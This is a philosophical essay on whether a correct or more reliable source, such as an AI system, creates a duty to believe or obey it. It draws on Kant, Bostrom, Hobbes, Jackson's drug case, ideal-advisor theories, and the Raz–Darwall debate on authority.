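# Whether one must follow a source that is right: correctness, obligation and deference to AI

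## The question and the words needed to answer it

Deference is believing or doing something because a source says so, rather than because one has judged the reasons oneself. Most people defer many times a day. They take a doctor's word for a diagnosis or a lawyer's for the meaning of a statute, usually without knowing the grounds. Philosophers have long asked when deference is sensible and whether it can ever be a duty. The same questions now arise for computer systems that outperform specialists at some tasks. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions X-rays and MRI scans, which AI systems in some cases read more accurately than doctors do.

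The case for a duty to defer fits in three lines:

1. This source is right more often than you are.
2. You should follow what is right.
3. So you must follow the source.

People who find this argument persuasive often add that nobody sensible turns down a cure that works. Each line sounds harmless, but the wording changes from one to the next. "Right" describes a track record in the first line and a particular answer in the second. "Should" becomes "must", and "follow" could mean several different acts.

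### Kant's guardians and Bostrom's principle

Kant made the best-known complaint against living by other people's judgement in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He defined enlightenment as emergence from "nonage", the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blamed this inability on laziness and cowardice. His examples of such guidance were a book that does a person's thinking, a pastor who acts as their conscience and a physician who prescribes their diet. With these to rely on, he wrote, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay".

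The patient in Kant's passage ends up with beliefs about food, so it is odd to say that he does not think. In *Kant on Enlightenment*, Proops takes Kant to mean thinking in a strict sense, which is forming a belief because one appreciates the grounds for it. A patient following a diet sheet is not strictly thinking, much as a toddler crossing the floor in an eighteenth-century baby walker is not strictly walking. Kant's complaint does not depend on the physician being wrong about the diet, so it also applies to sources that are right. Proops thinks Kant goes too far about experts in general, since paying a dietician is an ordinary division of labour. He finds the example of the pastor more convincing, because handing over one's conscience does seem strange. Moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement on someone else's word, has its own literature.

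The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended something close to the opposite in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that would greatly exceed human thinkers in almost every field. His principle of epistemic deference ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief) holds that such a machine's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, describes this as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, which fits Bostrom's qualifications. The principle is worded for opinions, but he had in mind using it for a very large decision, which values people should give a superintelligence. He suggested that they might leave some of that thinking to the machine, since their own ideas of what is good could be badly mistaken.

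Kant cares about what happens to the person who relies on a guardian, and Bostrom cares about whether the resulting beliefs are true, so they do not flatly contradict each other. Deference could give people more true beliefs and still leave them without insight into why those beliefs are true.

### Believing, doing, and letting the source decide

"You must follow the source" can mean that you must believe what it says, do what it says, or let it decide. The example of a navigation app is enough to distinguish these meanings.

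A driver leaving work opens an app that has live traffic data and far better information about the roads than she has. It estimates thirty minutes by the motorway and forty by the river road. She believes both figures and takes the river road because she likes it. She has not doubted the app or made a mistake about the traffic, because the app only estimated travel times and she chose her route for a different reason.

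A person can also follow a source while believing it is wrong. A courier whose employer requires drivers to take the route an app displays may take it even when sure that the app is wrong about tonight's traffic. Kant separated judging from obeying in this way when he praised Frederick the Great as the one ruler who could say "Argue as much as you please, but obey!" Kant held that an officer on duty must carry out an order he thinks mistaken but may publish his criticism of it as a scholar, and that citizens must pay a tax but may object to it in print.

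Letting the app decide goes further than taking its advice. When the driver takes the motorway because of the app's figures, she has judged that she wants to get home quickly tonight, and she can judge differently tomorrow. She would let the app decide if she gave up making that judgment, for example by buying a car that picks its own route and accepts no correction. Someone can choose to follow a source's advice a hundred times and still refuse to let it make the next decision. The driver can also hand over a single journey because she is tired and wants to talk to her passenger, without believing anything about a particular turning.

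Kant held that handovers of this kind must be temporary, since a person may postpone his own enlightenment for a while but may not give it up altogether. If a church council bound itself by oath to an unalterable doctrine in order to keep permanent guardianship over its members, he thought the contract would be void, because it would be a crime against human nature. Even if one rejects his reasons, good evidence that a source is right about today's question is not by itself evidence for deferring to it irrevocably.

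The app makes this look easier than it sometimes is, because it answers a narrow question. If the screen read "best for you tonight, all things considered", and the driver believed it but took the other road, she would seem weak-willed, or we would suspect that she did not really believe it. The closer a source's answers come to verdicts about what to do, the harder it is to believe them and not act on them. Even so, she could believe tonight's verdict and act on it, and still make tomorrow's decision herself.

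### The terms

"Correct" describes a single answer that is true or right. "Reliable" describes a source whose answers are usually correct. "Infallible" describes a source that cannot give a wrong answer, which is a stronger claim than that it never has. A reliable source can still be wrong when a less reliable one is right. Suppose a navigation app picks the faster of two routes 95 times in 100, the driver unaided picks it 80 times in 100, and their mistakes are independent. The app is much more reliable, but on about 4 trips in 100 (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04) it will be wrong and the driver right, and its record does not show which trips those are. Each of these terms also applies only to a particular subject. An app could be infallible about travel times and no help in deciding whether to visit one's mother.

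A reason counts in favour of an act, and other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes this kind of reason from the reason that motivated someone and the reason that merely explains what she did. If the motorway would save a driver ten minutes, that is a reason in favour of taking it. If she takes the river road because she likes the river, her liking for it is what motivated her. If she ends up by the river only because she was tired and missed the slip road, her tiredness explains her route but neither favoured it nor motivated her to choose it.

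An obligation is a requirement, and anyone who breaches it without an excuse does wrong. A driver who takes a route ten minutes slower for the view acts against a reason but wrongs nobody. If she had promised to collect a child at six, the same delay might breach an obligation. But that obligation would come from her promise, not from her navigation app, which would only have supplied the arrival time.

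In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes complained that people confuse advice with command because both are often phrased as imperatives. Someone who commands expects his will alone to be reason enough, while someone who gives counsel, Hobbes's word for advice, argues from the benefit to the hearer. A person may be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to do so. Counsel creates no such obligation, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the hearer himself, and if he covenants to follow it, it becomes a command.

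Parts of Hobbes's distinction between command and counsel are doubtful. He thought that every command aims at the commander's own good, but a lifeguard orders swimmers out of the water for their good. His explanation of why counsel does not bind also covers only refusals that hurt nobody else. But his distinction does not depend on the quality of the advice. He thought that where there are infallible rules, such as those of geometry for engines and buildings, someone who knows the rule gives better counsel than all the experience in the world could, and he still called it counsel. He also classed Jesus's words "Sell all thou hast; give it to the poor" as counsel, because they appeal to the hearer's own reward in heaven, although his Christian readers believed that Jesus could not be mistaken. By the same test, "turn left" on a navigation screen is advice, even though it is phrased as a command.

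Authority divides in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, substantively revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgements are reasons for belief, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons for action. A theoretical authority, also called an epistemic authority, is a source so much better placed than you on a subject that its word is a strong reason to believe. A practical authority has the standing to impose duties on others by telling them what to do. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a duty to keep to it. Most theorists hold that this duty is content-independent, meaning that it depends on who issued the directive and not on the merits of the limit.

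The difference is clear when the app or the legislature makes a mistake. If the app displays 55 on a road where the legal limit is 65, the app is wrong, and the driver has no legal duty to keep to 55. But the limit is still 55 if the legislature sets it there when 65 would have been wiser. However, the same encyclopedia entry cites the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd among those who find the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as theoretical authorities on duties people already have.

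Epistemic authority is also relative to a person. Lange borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, on which a source is an authority for someone in a particular field at a particular time if she correctly believes that it is in a substantially better position than she is to find out what she wants to know, and that it is able and prepared to help her do so. The app may be an authority for a visitor but not for a taxi driver with thirty years' experience. A superior source that nobody has recognized as superior does not meet this definition.

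Whether a machine can be an epistemic authority is open to dispute. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that people do not usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as authorities, because these tools have no expertise, judgement or responsibility. Users trust them for their design and calibration, and adjust that trust with experience, as the owner of a washing machine learns how far to believe the finishing time on its display. The paper later accepts that many people do grant epistemic authority to a calculator, so the distinction is not firm. Lange judges by performance and counts some AI systems as "artificial epistemic authorities". Performance is enough for the three-line argument, because its first line concerns only how often the source is right.

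The washing machine differs from a chatbot in one important way, because its owner sees every error when the cycle ends late. Lack and colleagues think that a chatbot's fluent language encourages people to rely on the text without checking it. They cite a figure that under 1% of users click through from Google's AI-written search summaries to verify the source. This figure shows that few people check the summaries, but it doesn't measure how firmly they believe them.

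Deference is narrower than agreement. If the app suggests the motorway and the driver remembers the roadworks by the river and works out for herself that the motorway is quicker, she agrees with the app but does not defer to it. Deference is also narrower than handing a mental task to a tool, which Lack and colleagues include under "cognitive deference". Someone who writes a shopping list so that she doesn't have to remember the items is not deferring to anyone.

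### Why imagine a source that cannot be wrong

No infallible source exists, and Lange warns that a strong statistical record can make an AI system look like one. The idea of an infallible source is still useful because it removes the easiest objection to the claim that one must follow a reliable source, which is that the source might be wrong this time. That objection is often a good one, but it makes the dispute about error rates and gets weaker as the source improves. Someone with no other objection has more or less agreed to obey the source once its errors are rare enough.

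Suppose the app cannot be wrong about travel times and the driver knows this. She can no longer reasonably believe that the river road is quicker, so the case for believing the app is as strong as it could be. But she may still like the river, and any objection she has to a car that will not let her choose still stands. Kant's complaint also still applies, since a patient with a perfect diet sheet may have no idea why it is right.

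A reply that fails against an infallible source may still be good against a real one. "It might be wrong", for example, is a fair reply to any existing software. It also matters that the driver knows the app is infallible, because she would be in a quite different position if she had no way of finding out.

One must also specify what the source cannot be wrong about. A source that cannot be wrong about travel times does not settle what a person should do. But if a source cannot be wrong about her obligations and reports that she has one, then she has it. She already had it before the report, just as the speed limit was in force before the app displayed it.

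## From "the advice is correct" to "you must follow it"

The three-line case for deference runs several steps together. Taken apart, with the source's advice assumed to be correct, it looks like this:

1. The source advises you to do something, and its advice is correct.
2. If advice to do something is correct, you should do it.
3. If you should do something, you are obliged to do it.
4. If you are obliged to do what a source advises, you are obliged to follow the source.
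5. So you are obliged to follow the source.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The first premise is an assumption about the source. The other three are general claims, and all are doubtful. The last, about following the source, is the easiest to start with.

### Advice about a duty one already has

Suppose Maya borrowed fifty pounds from a colleague and forgot about it. Three months later, a friend who saw the loan tells her, "You owe her the money." The friend is right, and Maya must pay because she borrowed the money. Her friend is only reporting an obligation that already exists, just as the navigation app displays a speed limit already in force.

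Maya is therefore obliged to do what her friend advised, which is different from being obliged to follow her friend. If she doesn't pay, she wrongs her colleague, not her friend. The debt also doesn't oblige her to act on whatever her friend tells her next week. The premise is true if "follow the source" just means doing something the source happened to recommend, but then the conclusion is much weaker than it sounds.

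Until June, Maya could plead that she had forgotten the loan, and the friend's reminder removes that excuse. Some philosophers would say it does more. *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (Spelman 2017) argues that a person's moral obligations depend on what she believes. On this view, Maya arguably had no obligation to pay while she had forgotten the loan, and the friend helped create one. But he did so by informing her, as an old bank statement could have done. A court, unlike the friend, would have practical authority over her. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz has the best-known theory of whether superior knowledge alone can give anyone such authority.

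### Correct advice that reports no duty

Most advice concerns things that nobody owes to anyone. A chess program correctly identifies a knight move as the strongest, but the player chooses a bishop attack because she finds it more interesting. A dietician is right about the best diet for a healthy man of fifty, who keeps eating cheese. A friend is right that it would be good to give a month's salary to a flood appeal. We can say "you should" in all three cases, even though nobody is obligated to follow the advice.

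Spelman makes the same point with charity and table manners. Someone should perhaps give more to charity without being obliged to, because the gift may be supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires). She ought to keep her elbows off the table, but only as a matter of etiquette. To tell the difference, he proposes asking whether a person looking back could truthfully admit to having violated a moral obligation. The chess player who loses may well say "I should have moved the knight," but it would be bizarre for her to confess to a breach of duty.

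This test relies on how people ordinarily use the words, and a moral theory can contradict that usage, as objective consequentialism does. Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* defines it as the view that any option is wrong if it produces less value than another option the person has. If that is true, the best act is always obligatory, and giving a month's salary to the flood appeal is required, provided no other use of the money would do more good. An objective consequentialist can therefore accept the step from "should" to "obliged".

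On this theory, no act goes beyond duty, which many people find hard to believe. The theory also doesn't make most correct advice obligatory. It obliges people to do what is best overall, counting everyone, whereas the chess program is right about winning and the dietician is right about health. Following correct advice about either could still be wrong. So even a consequentialist needs a source that is right about what is best overall, and most sources address much narrower questions.

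Ignoring correct advice is often unreasonable, whether or not one is obliged to follow it. But even if the man with the cheese is unreasonable, the dietician has no complaint against him, and it is not clear that anyone else does.

### The doctor and the three drugs

A person may have no way of knowing that advice is correct, which complicates the seemingly obvious claim that one should do what correct advice recommends. The philosopher Frank Jackson published the standard example of this problem in 1991, as an objection to theories that judge acts by their actual results.

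Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient, John, for a skin complaint that is minor but not trivial. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which. Nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe A, even though she knows that it is not the best of the three drugs.

Suppose, for illustration, that drug A is worth 80 for certain, a complete cure is worth 100 and John's death is worth −500. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. With even odds, B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−500) = −200, compared with 80 for A, so A is the sensible choice.

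Now an adviser tells Jill that B is the cure. Let r be her confidence, from 0 to 1, that the adviser is right. The expected value of B becomes

100r − 500(1 − r) = 600r − 500.

This exceeds 80 only if r is greater than 580/600, or about 0.967. If Jill is 95% confident, B is worth 70, so she should still give A. At 99%, B is worth 94, so she should give B.

The 95% case counts against the view that a more reliable source settles what to do. The adviser is far better than Jill at identifying the cure, since she can do no better than a coin toss alone. She should therefore believe that B is probably the cure, but she should not prescribe it, because she has a safe alternative and a mistake would kill John. If drug A did not exist, and leaving the complaint alone were worth 0, she would need only r above 0.833 to justify giving B. The confidence she needs depends on her alternatives and on how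 bad an error would be.

The threshold also depends on how one scores the outcomes. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns arbitrary values to a version of the case, with 75 for the safe treatment, 100 for the cure and −100 for death, which lowers the threshold to 0.875. Feldman doubts that real doctors could do such sums. He found a website listing at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, and each could lead to thousands of outcomes whose values and probabilities no doctor knows. So hospitals should not treat 0.967 as a rule. The comparison behind it is more reliable, since a doctor can see without numbers that risking a fatal error requires more confidence than risking a harmless one.

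Suppose B is the cure and the adviser has said so, but Jill is only 90% confident in him. Philosophers disagree about what she ought to do.

Objectivists hold that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whatever she knows about them, so Jill ought to give B. Graham offers a qualified defence of this position. In his example, Chen is about to flip a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet, and has no way of knowing that someone has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, but that nobody could blame her for it. She would be to blame for *not* flipping it, since as far as she can tell, helping Gomez would burden no one. On this view, people commonly do wrong without being to blame. A man who mistakenly leaves a cloakroom with someone else's identical jacket has violated the owner's rights,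 although no one should be indignant with him.

According to evidence-relative theories, what a person ought to do depends on her evidence, so drug A is the one Jill ought to give. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, defends such a theory and argues that objectivism gives Jill dangerous guidance. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, so if she is an objectivist, she believes she ought not to give it. A rational person intends to do what she believes she ought to do, so Jill would have to give up the safe drug and risk John's life to treat a skin complaint.

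Graham answers the general complaint that objectivism is useless under uncertainty. A selfish person who believes that only pleasure makes her life go well can combine that belief with a reasonable decision theory and choose sensibly among risky options. He sees no reason why a conscientious person could not do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* adds that such a person's concern to avoid wrongdoing comes in degrees and is sensitive to how wrong each option is. So Jill could give A, believing it was certainly a minor wrong, to avoid the risk of a terrible one. This is coherent, but it is odd to call her act wrong when every careful doctor would do it. Spelman's test also counts against objectivism. If Jill later learns that B was the cure, she may say that she should have prescribed it,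 but it's hard to imagine her admitting that she violated an obligation by prescribing A.

Advice is also a problem for the evidence-relative theory. An adviser who knows that B is the cure will naturally say "You ought to give B." If the truth of this depends on the evidence Jill has when he speaks, his statement is false, even though it is the only good advice he could give. Kiesewetter's solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she has to act, and by then she will have heard the adviser. The advice can help make itself true by giving her evidence, as a laboratory report would, and the adviser needs no authority to command her.

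If Jill doesn't trust the adviser, Kiesewetter thinks that what she ought to do depends on whether her mistrust is justified. If it is unjustified, she already has sufficient evidence that B is the cure and is failing to use it, so she ought to give B. If it is justified, she ought to give A, and an adviser who tells her that she ought to give B says something false, even though he is right about the drug. This second case is the clearest counterexample to the premise that one should do whatever correct advice recommends.

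It also explains why Kiesewetter ties the "ought" to evidence rather than belief. If Jill's obligations followed her beliefs, she could escape an unwelcome one by refusing to believe a good adviser. Spelman accepts an even harsher consequence of the belief-based view, that Hitler's order of genocide was permissible if Hitler believed it was best. Kiesewetter's theory has the uncomfortable consequence that a bystander who knows B is the cure, but keeps it to himself, could truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter accepts this, but says the remark would be misleading because people assume such statements rest on the best information available.

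Kiesewetter and Graham agree on little else here, but both reject the view that there are two kinds of "ought" and that both sides are right. Jill has one prescription to write and needs one answer. Zimmerman (2006), in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?*, defends a refined version of the view that obligation concerns expected value, and concedes that there may be no very helpful answer to what to do when one does not know what one ought to do.

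The dispute makes little difference to the argument for deference. If the objectivist is right, correct advice always matches what Jill ought to do, but she is not to blame for ignoring it when she has no good grounds for trusting it. If the evidence-relative theorist is right, she ought to ignore it when she lacks those grounds. On either view, a stranger who names the right drug cannot fairly accuse her of misconduct for prescribing another.

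### What a fully informed version of oneself would advise

One family of theories, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, connects reasons to advice much more closely. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, what is good for a person is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed about himself and his situation and reasoned without error. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him even if he never finds out.

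Michael Smith developed a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, what I have reason to do is what a fully rational version of me would want me to do in my actual circumstances. That version of me is an adviser rather than an example to copy. If I have just lost a squash match and am furious, a perfectly calm version of me would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But he knows that I would probably hit the winner with my racket if I went near him, so he advises me to leave the court.

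These theories are the best available support for the argument. Maya's friend reported a debt that already existed, whereas the ideal adviser's wishes determine what is good for Lonnie. And if a person's reasons consist in what such an adviser would recommend, it makes no sense to ask whether she has any reason to follow the recommendation.

Critics have asked whether the ideal adviser could exist even in theory, and why his opinion should matter. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare all the lives open to me, the adviser must know what each is like to live. But part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community may be not knowing much about the alternatives, and someone who has sampled every other life cannot experience that one as its members do. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel thinks that the limitations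 these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value things. Sobel also suggests that a being with so much knowledge might see my ordinary life as I would see a life with severe brain damage, and conclude that I would be better off dead.

Murphy counts Rosati among those who object that the desires of our hypothetical selves would lack authority over us. Taking in all that information would change a person's character a good deal, and the resulting person might have little in common with the one who asked for advice. Lonnie can reasonably wonder why he should care what this person wants for him.

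Defenders can reply that Lonnie's adviser only has to know about dehydration and milk, and can otherwise be just like Lonnie. This works well for choosing a drink, but for larger choices someone has to decide which information is relevant, which is difficult without already having some idea of what is good for the person. Another objection, from Loeb (1995), is that Railton's idealization undermines the connection he wanted between a person's good and that person's own motivation.

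In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks why a theory of value should appeal to well-informed desires rather than actual ones. People trust a working watch because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. Someone who believes that truths about value are independent of our desires can likewise say that information makes desires better at tracking those truths. A theorist who thinks that desires *create* the truths about value cannot say this, because on her view there is nothing for desires to track. Enoch suspects that such theorists appeal to well-informed desires only to avoid embarrassing results, such as the result that milk is good for Lonnie.

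Sobel had attacked the full-information approach, but he defended idealization against this charge, arguing that information lets a person's desires respond to an option as it really is. Lonnie wants milk under a false impression of what it will do to him, so his desire isn't quite for the thing he would get. Others compare value with colour. Whether a jacket is red may depend on how it looks to people, but everyone judges its colour by daylight rather than nightclub lighting. *On the limits of idealized values* points out that people often ask themselves what they would think if they understood a situation better. Enoch was not persuaded and answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems good in cases like Lonnie's, where the mistake is about a fact, but it is less convincing when the adviser has had to become a different sort of person to give the advice.

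Even if all these objections fail, the theories establish only what is good for Lonnie or what he has reason to do, and he wrongs nobody by drinking the milk. Smith does try to derive moral requirements as well, but he needs the further claim that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, which many philosophers doubt. The ideal adviser is also hypothetical. Any actual adviser, however good, can only estimate what a fully informed Lonnie would want, so its advice is again a report that Lonnie needs grounds for believing. The theory doesn't help Jill either, because she doesn't know that her fully informed self would want her to prescribe B. She would gladly prescribe it if she did.

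### Whether there is a duty to believe what is true

The same argument can be made about belief. The source says something true, one should believe what is true, and so one must believe the source. This seems stronger than the argument about action, because preferences, such as a liking for bishop attacks or cheese, aren't reasons against believing something true.

But a duty to believe whatever is true would be extremely burdensome. There is a true answer to how many tiles are on the surgery ceiling and how many names in an old telephone directory begin with M, but nobody does wrong by having no opinion on either. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities, since memory and attention are limited.

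A duty to believe every truth would be impossible to fulfil for some truths, because they become false when somebody believes them. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) discuss the sentence "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining." This could easily be true of a shower over an empty island. But anyone who believed it would also believe that it is raining there, which would make the sentence false.

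W. K. Clifford's 1877 principle for the ethics of belief was that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, which one can obey by believing very little. William James replied in 1896 that people have two aims, to gain truth and to avoid error, and can reasonably differ over how much weight to give each. Depending on the weights, a person could do anything from believing everything he is told, if he cared only about truth, to suspending judgement about nearly everything, if he cared only about avoiding error.

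A conditional requirement is more plausible. Someone who considers a question that her evidence clearly settles is making a mistake if she believes the opposite or claims to have no idea. Thomas Kelly (2003) gives the example of a man who plans to see a film and doesn't want to know how it ends. He does nothing wrong by leaving the room when people discuss it. But if someone obviously reliable blurts out the ending, he has strong reason to believe it, even if he would rather not. A person therefore need not consult a reliable source about everything, but once she has heard its answer, she may not be able to reasonably disbelieve it.

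Even then, her mistake is one of reasoning, and it's not obvious that she wrongs anyone. People also can't adopt a belief just by deciding to, as they can decide to repay a loan, so a duty to believe would be hard to obey. But they can look things up, ask and check, and some people are obliged to. Jill owes it to John to find out the correct dose of a drug before she prescribes it, and she would wrong him by guessing, even if she guessed right. She owes him this because he is her patient, and she has no such duty to learn how many tiles are on the ceiling.

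## Whether knowing better gives a right to be obeyed

Maya's friend knew that she owed the money, but he had no authority over her. A court that ordered her to pay would have that authority. Anyone who thinks that a source is entitled to obedience because it knows better has to explain how knowledge could give it the authority that the friend lacked. The best-known explanation comes from Joseph Raz, who called it the service conception because it treats authority as a service to the people subject to it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz describes the problem as whether anything could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, which he first published in the 1980s, has three parts.

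### How better judgement could create a duty

According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator deciding where to put a fence between two gardens, for instance, should look at the neighbours' deeds and ignore her own convenience.

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, one normally shows that A has authority over B by showing that B is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him if he accepts A's directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow those reasons directly (*The Morality of Freedom*, 1986, quoted in McBride, *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, 2011). Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, traces the idea to a comparison with advice. A person might take a friend's advice so as not to hurt her feelings, but the normal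 reason for taking advice is that it is probably sound. Raz thought the normal reason for accepting authority was much the same.

According to the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of a person's other reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. The arbitrator has already considered the deeds, so neighbours who accept her authority should not decide again by combining her ruling with their own opinion of the deeds. They may still respond to something outside her task. For example, they can stop digging if her boundary line runs over a gas main that nobody mentioned.

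Raz defends pre-emption by arguing that people lose the benefit of a better judge if they keep correcting it. Suppose the navigation app picks the faster of two routes on 95 trips in 100, the driver picks it on 80, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 23 trips in 100, and the app is right on 19 of those. If the driver always follows the app, she gets 95 trips right. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, with no special insight into when it is wrong, she gets 87.5. Overruling the app improves her results only if she is right on more than half of the trips where she does it.

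Together these claims would supply a missing step in the argument for following a source. If a source judged my reasons better than I do, it would have authority over me, and I would have a duty to do as it directs even when it was mistaken.

For Raz, a source that knows better does not always have authority. It may have authority over one person but not another, since a visitor might do better by obeying the app and a taxi driver might not. McBride also notes that in 2006 Raz limited authority to matters on which it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) mentions romantic choices as a case where acting on one's own judgement may matter more than choosing correctly. Raz also says that meeting the normal justification thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for authority, although much of the debate has treated it as sufficient.

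### Weighing advice without obeying it

Himma objects that people can often benefit from an expert's judgement without giving up their own. His doctor, who knows much better than he does what his health requires, tells him to eat more fruit and vegetables. He would be foolish to ignore her, but he can give her opinion great weight and still decide for himself. Himma thinks this is more prudent than simply obeying her, because he also has an interest in running his own life. The doctor is then only a theoretical authority, whose word is strong evidence.

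Whether giving a doctor's advice great weight secures the benefit depends on how well the patient judges when to overrule her. The driver who overruled the app in half the cases where they differed lost half of what it could have added to her own record. Himma accepts that a patient who cannot competently assess his doctor's advice risks disaster by second-guessing her, and may be justified in treating her word as final. Someone who knows that an adviser is always sincere and infallible about his interests may be justified in doing the same. Himma is tempted to think that people are seldom able to second-guess experts well, though he leaves this to empirical research and says that the opposite case is not unusual. He points to cancer patients who check their physicians' recommendations against the latest studies, but this example doesn't show that they do better as a result.

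His objection therefore weakens as the source improves, and almost disappears for a source known to be infallible. But this shows only that a person may have good reason to adopt a policy of obeying a perfect adviser about his own interests, and is imprudent if he doesn't. It doesn't give anyone a right to his obedience.

### The pension adviser and the sergeant

Stephen Darwall centres his criticism of Raz on this gap, using an example about his own retirement. He has reasons to save, he would act on them more successfully if he simply followed a financial expert's directives, and the value of making his own financial choices does not outweigh this. The normal justification thesis then seems to give the expert authority over him, but Darwall thinks that she plainly has none. She can tell him what he should do, but she has no standing to order him to do it, so if he leaves the money in a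 current account he is being foolish but not disobedient.

A sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups is in a different position. According to Darwall's book *The Second Person Standpoint*, a private who ignores a valid order not only makes a mistake but in some sense wrongs the sergeant, to whom he is accountable, and his reason to do the push-ups does not depend on their doing any good. Darwall (2011) concludes in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that the benefits of obedience are the wrong kind of reason for authority. They may show that it would be useful to treat someone as entitled to command, but not that she is entitled. Similarly, an office might run more smoothly if everyone treated an unpopular colleague as the thief, but that would not make him guilty.

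Surprisingly, Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority. As McBride reconstructs his reply, before the expert names a fund, she knows better than Darwall which one he should choose. Once she has named it and he believes her, he knows too, so the normal justification thesis no longer applies. The argument works only if he can know that she is an expert, which raises difficulties of its own. It also assumes that her directive is conditional, so that she tells him which fund to choose *if* he is going to invest in one. To tell him simply to invest, she would need to know a great deal about the rest of his life.

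This reply protects Raz's theory but makes it much less useful to a defender of deference. If a source can pass on its answer, and doing so ends its claim to authority, then a source whose only advantage is knowledge never has authority for long. The theory then supports authority only where a directive does something that information cannot, such as coordinating many people or fixing a vague boundary. Before a legislature chooses which side of the road people must drive on, for example, there is no correct side for it to report. On this view, an app that predicts travel times has no authority, but one that assigned cars to different streets to prevent a jam might have some, because each driver would have reason to follow the common plan.

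The reply may not work even for the pension. Suppose Darwall believes the expert about the fund but is bad at saving, and would put the money away only if he thought of her instructions as orders. He now knows what she knows about the fund, yet he would still comply better with his reasons by treating her word as binding. The thesis seems to apply again, but it is still hard to believe that he owes her obedience, so his objection survives in this case.

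Viehoff gives the example most favourable to authority based on expertise. A passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and another passenger, a doctor, cannot perform the resuscitation himself but can direct me through it. I have a duty to try to save the sick man, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do it, so I ought to do what he says because he says it. The doctor's knowledge does seem to produce a duty to obey, but his orders would not give me a good reason to save the man if I didn't already have one. And if I refuse to follow them, I wrong the sick man rather than the doctor.

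Viehoff and Darwall could both be right about the plane case, because they use "authority" differently. Viehoff means the power to impose duties by giving directives, which the doctor has while the emergency lasts. Darwall means the standing to demand obedience and to hold people accountable for refusing, and the doctor's skill does not give him that. Perhaps the doctor may still demand that I cooperate, but any other passenger may do so too on the sick man's behalf, even one who knows no medicine.

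### Ruling over people who doubt the expert

Governments claim authority more like the sergeant's than the doctor's, and they enforce it. A tradition going back to Plato holds that those who know best should rule. The political philosopher David Estlund calls such a regime "epistocracy". In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know them better than others. He denies that knowing better gives them authority, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

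Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. So although it would be stupid to vote on a life-and-death medical decision, medicine doesn't show that knowledge gives a right to rule. A defender of epistocracy needs some further principle connecting the two. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound, Estlund considers the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the laws. Whether Catholics had a right to rule would then depend only on whether Catholicism was correct. Few people accept that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when made for economists.

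Estlund's own explanation is that a justification for political authority must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. The objections of the crazy and the vicious don't count, so a racist cannot defeat a good law by refusing to accept equality. But a point of view can be qualified and still mistaken. He says that even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, it does not follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The source is again infallible, but some of the people it would govern reasonably doubt that, and making the pipeline more reliable would not answer their objection.

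Viehoff cites doubts about whether the requirement excludes every form of epistocracy and whether there is a principled way to separate qualified views from the rest. The second doubt seems more serious, because what the requirement excludes depends on the list of people whose objections count, which Estlund deliberately leaves unfinished.

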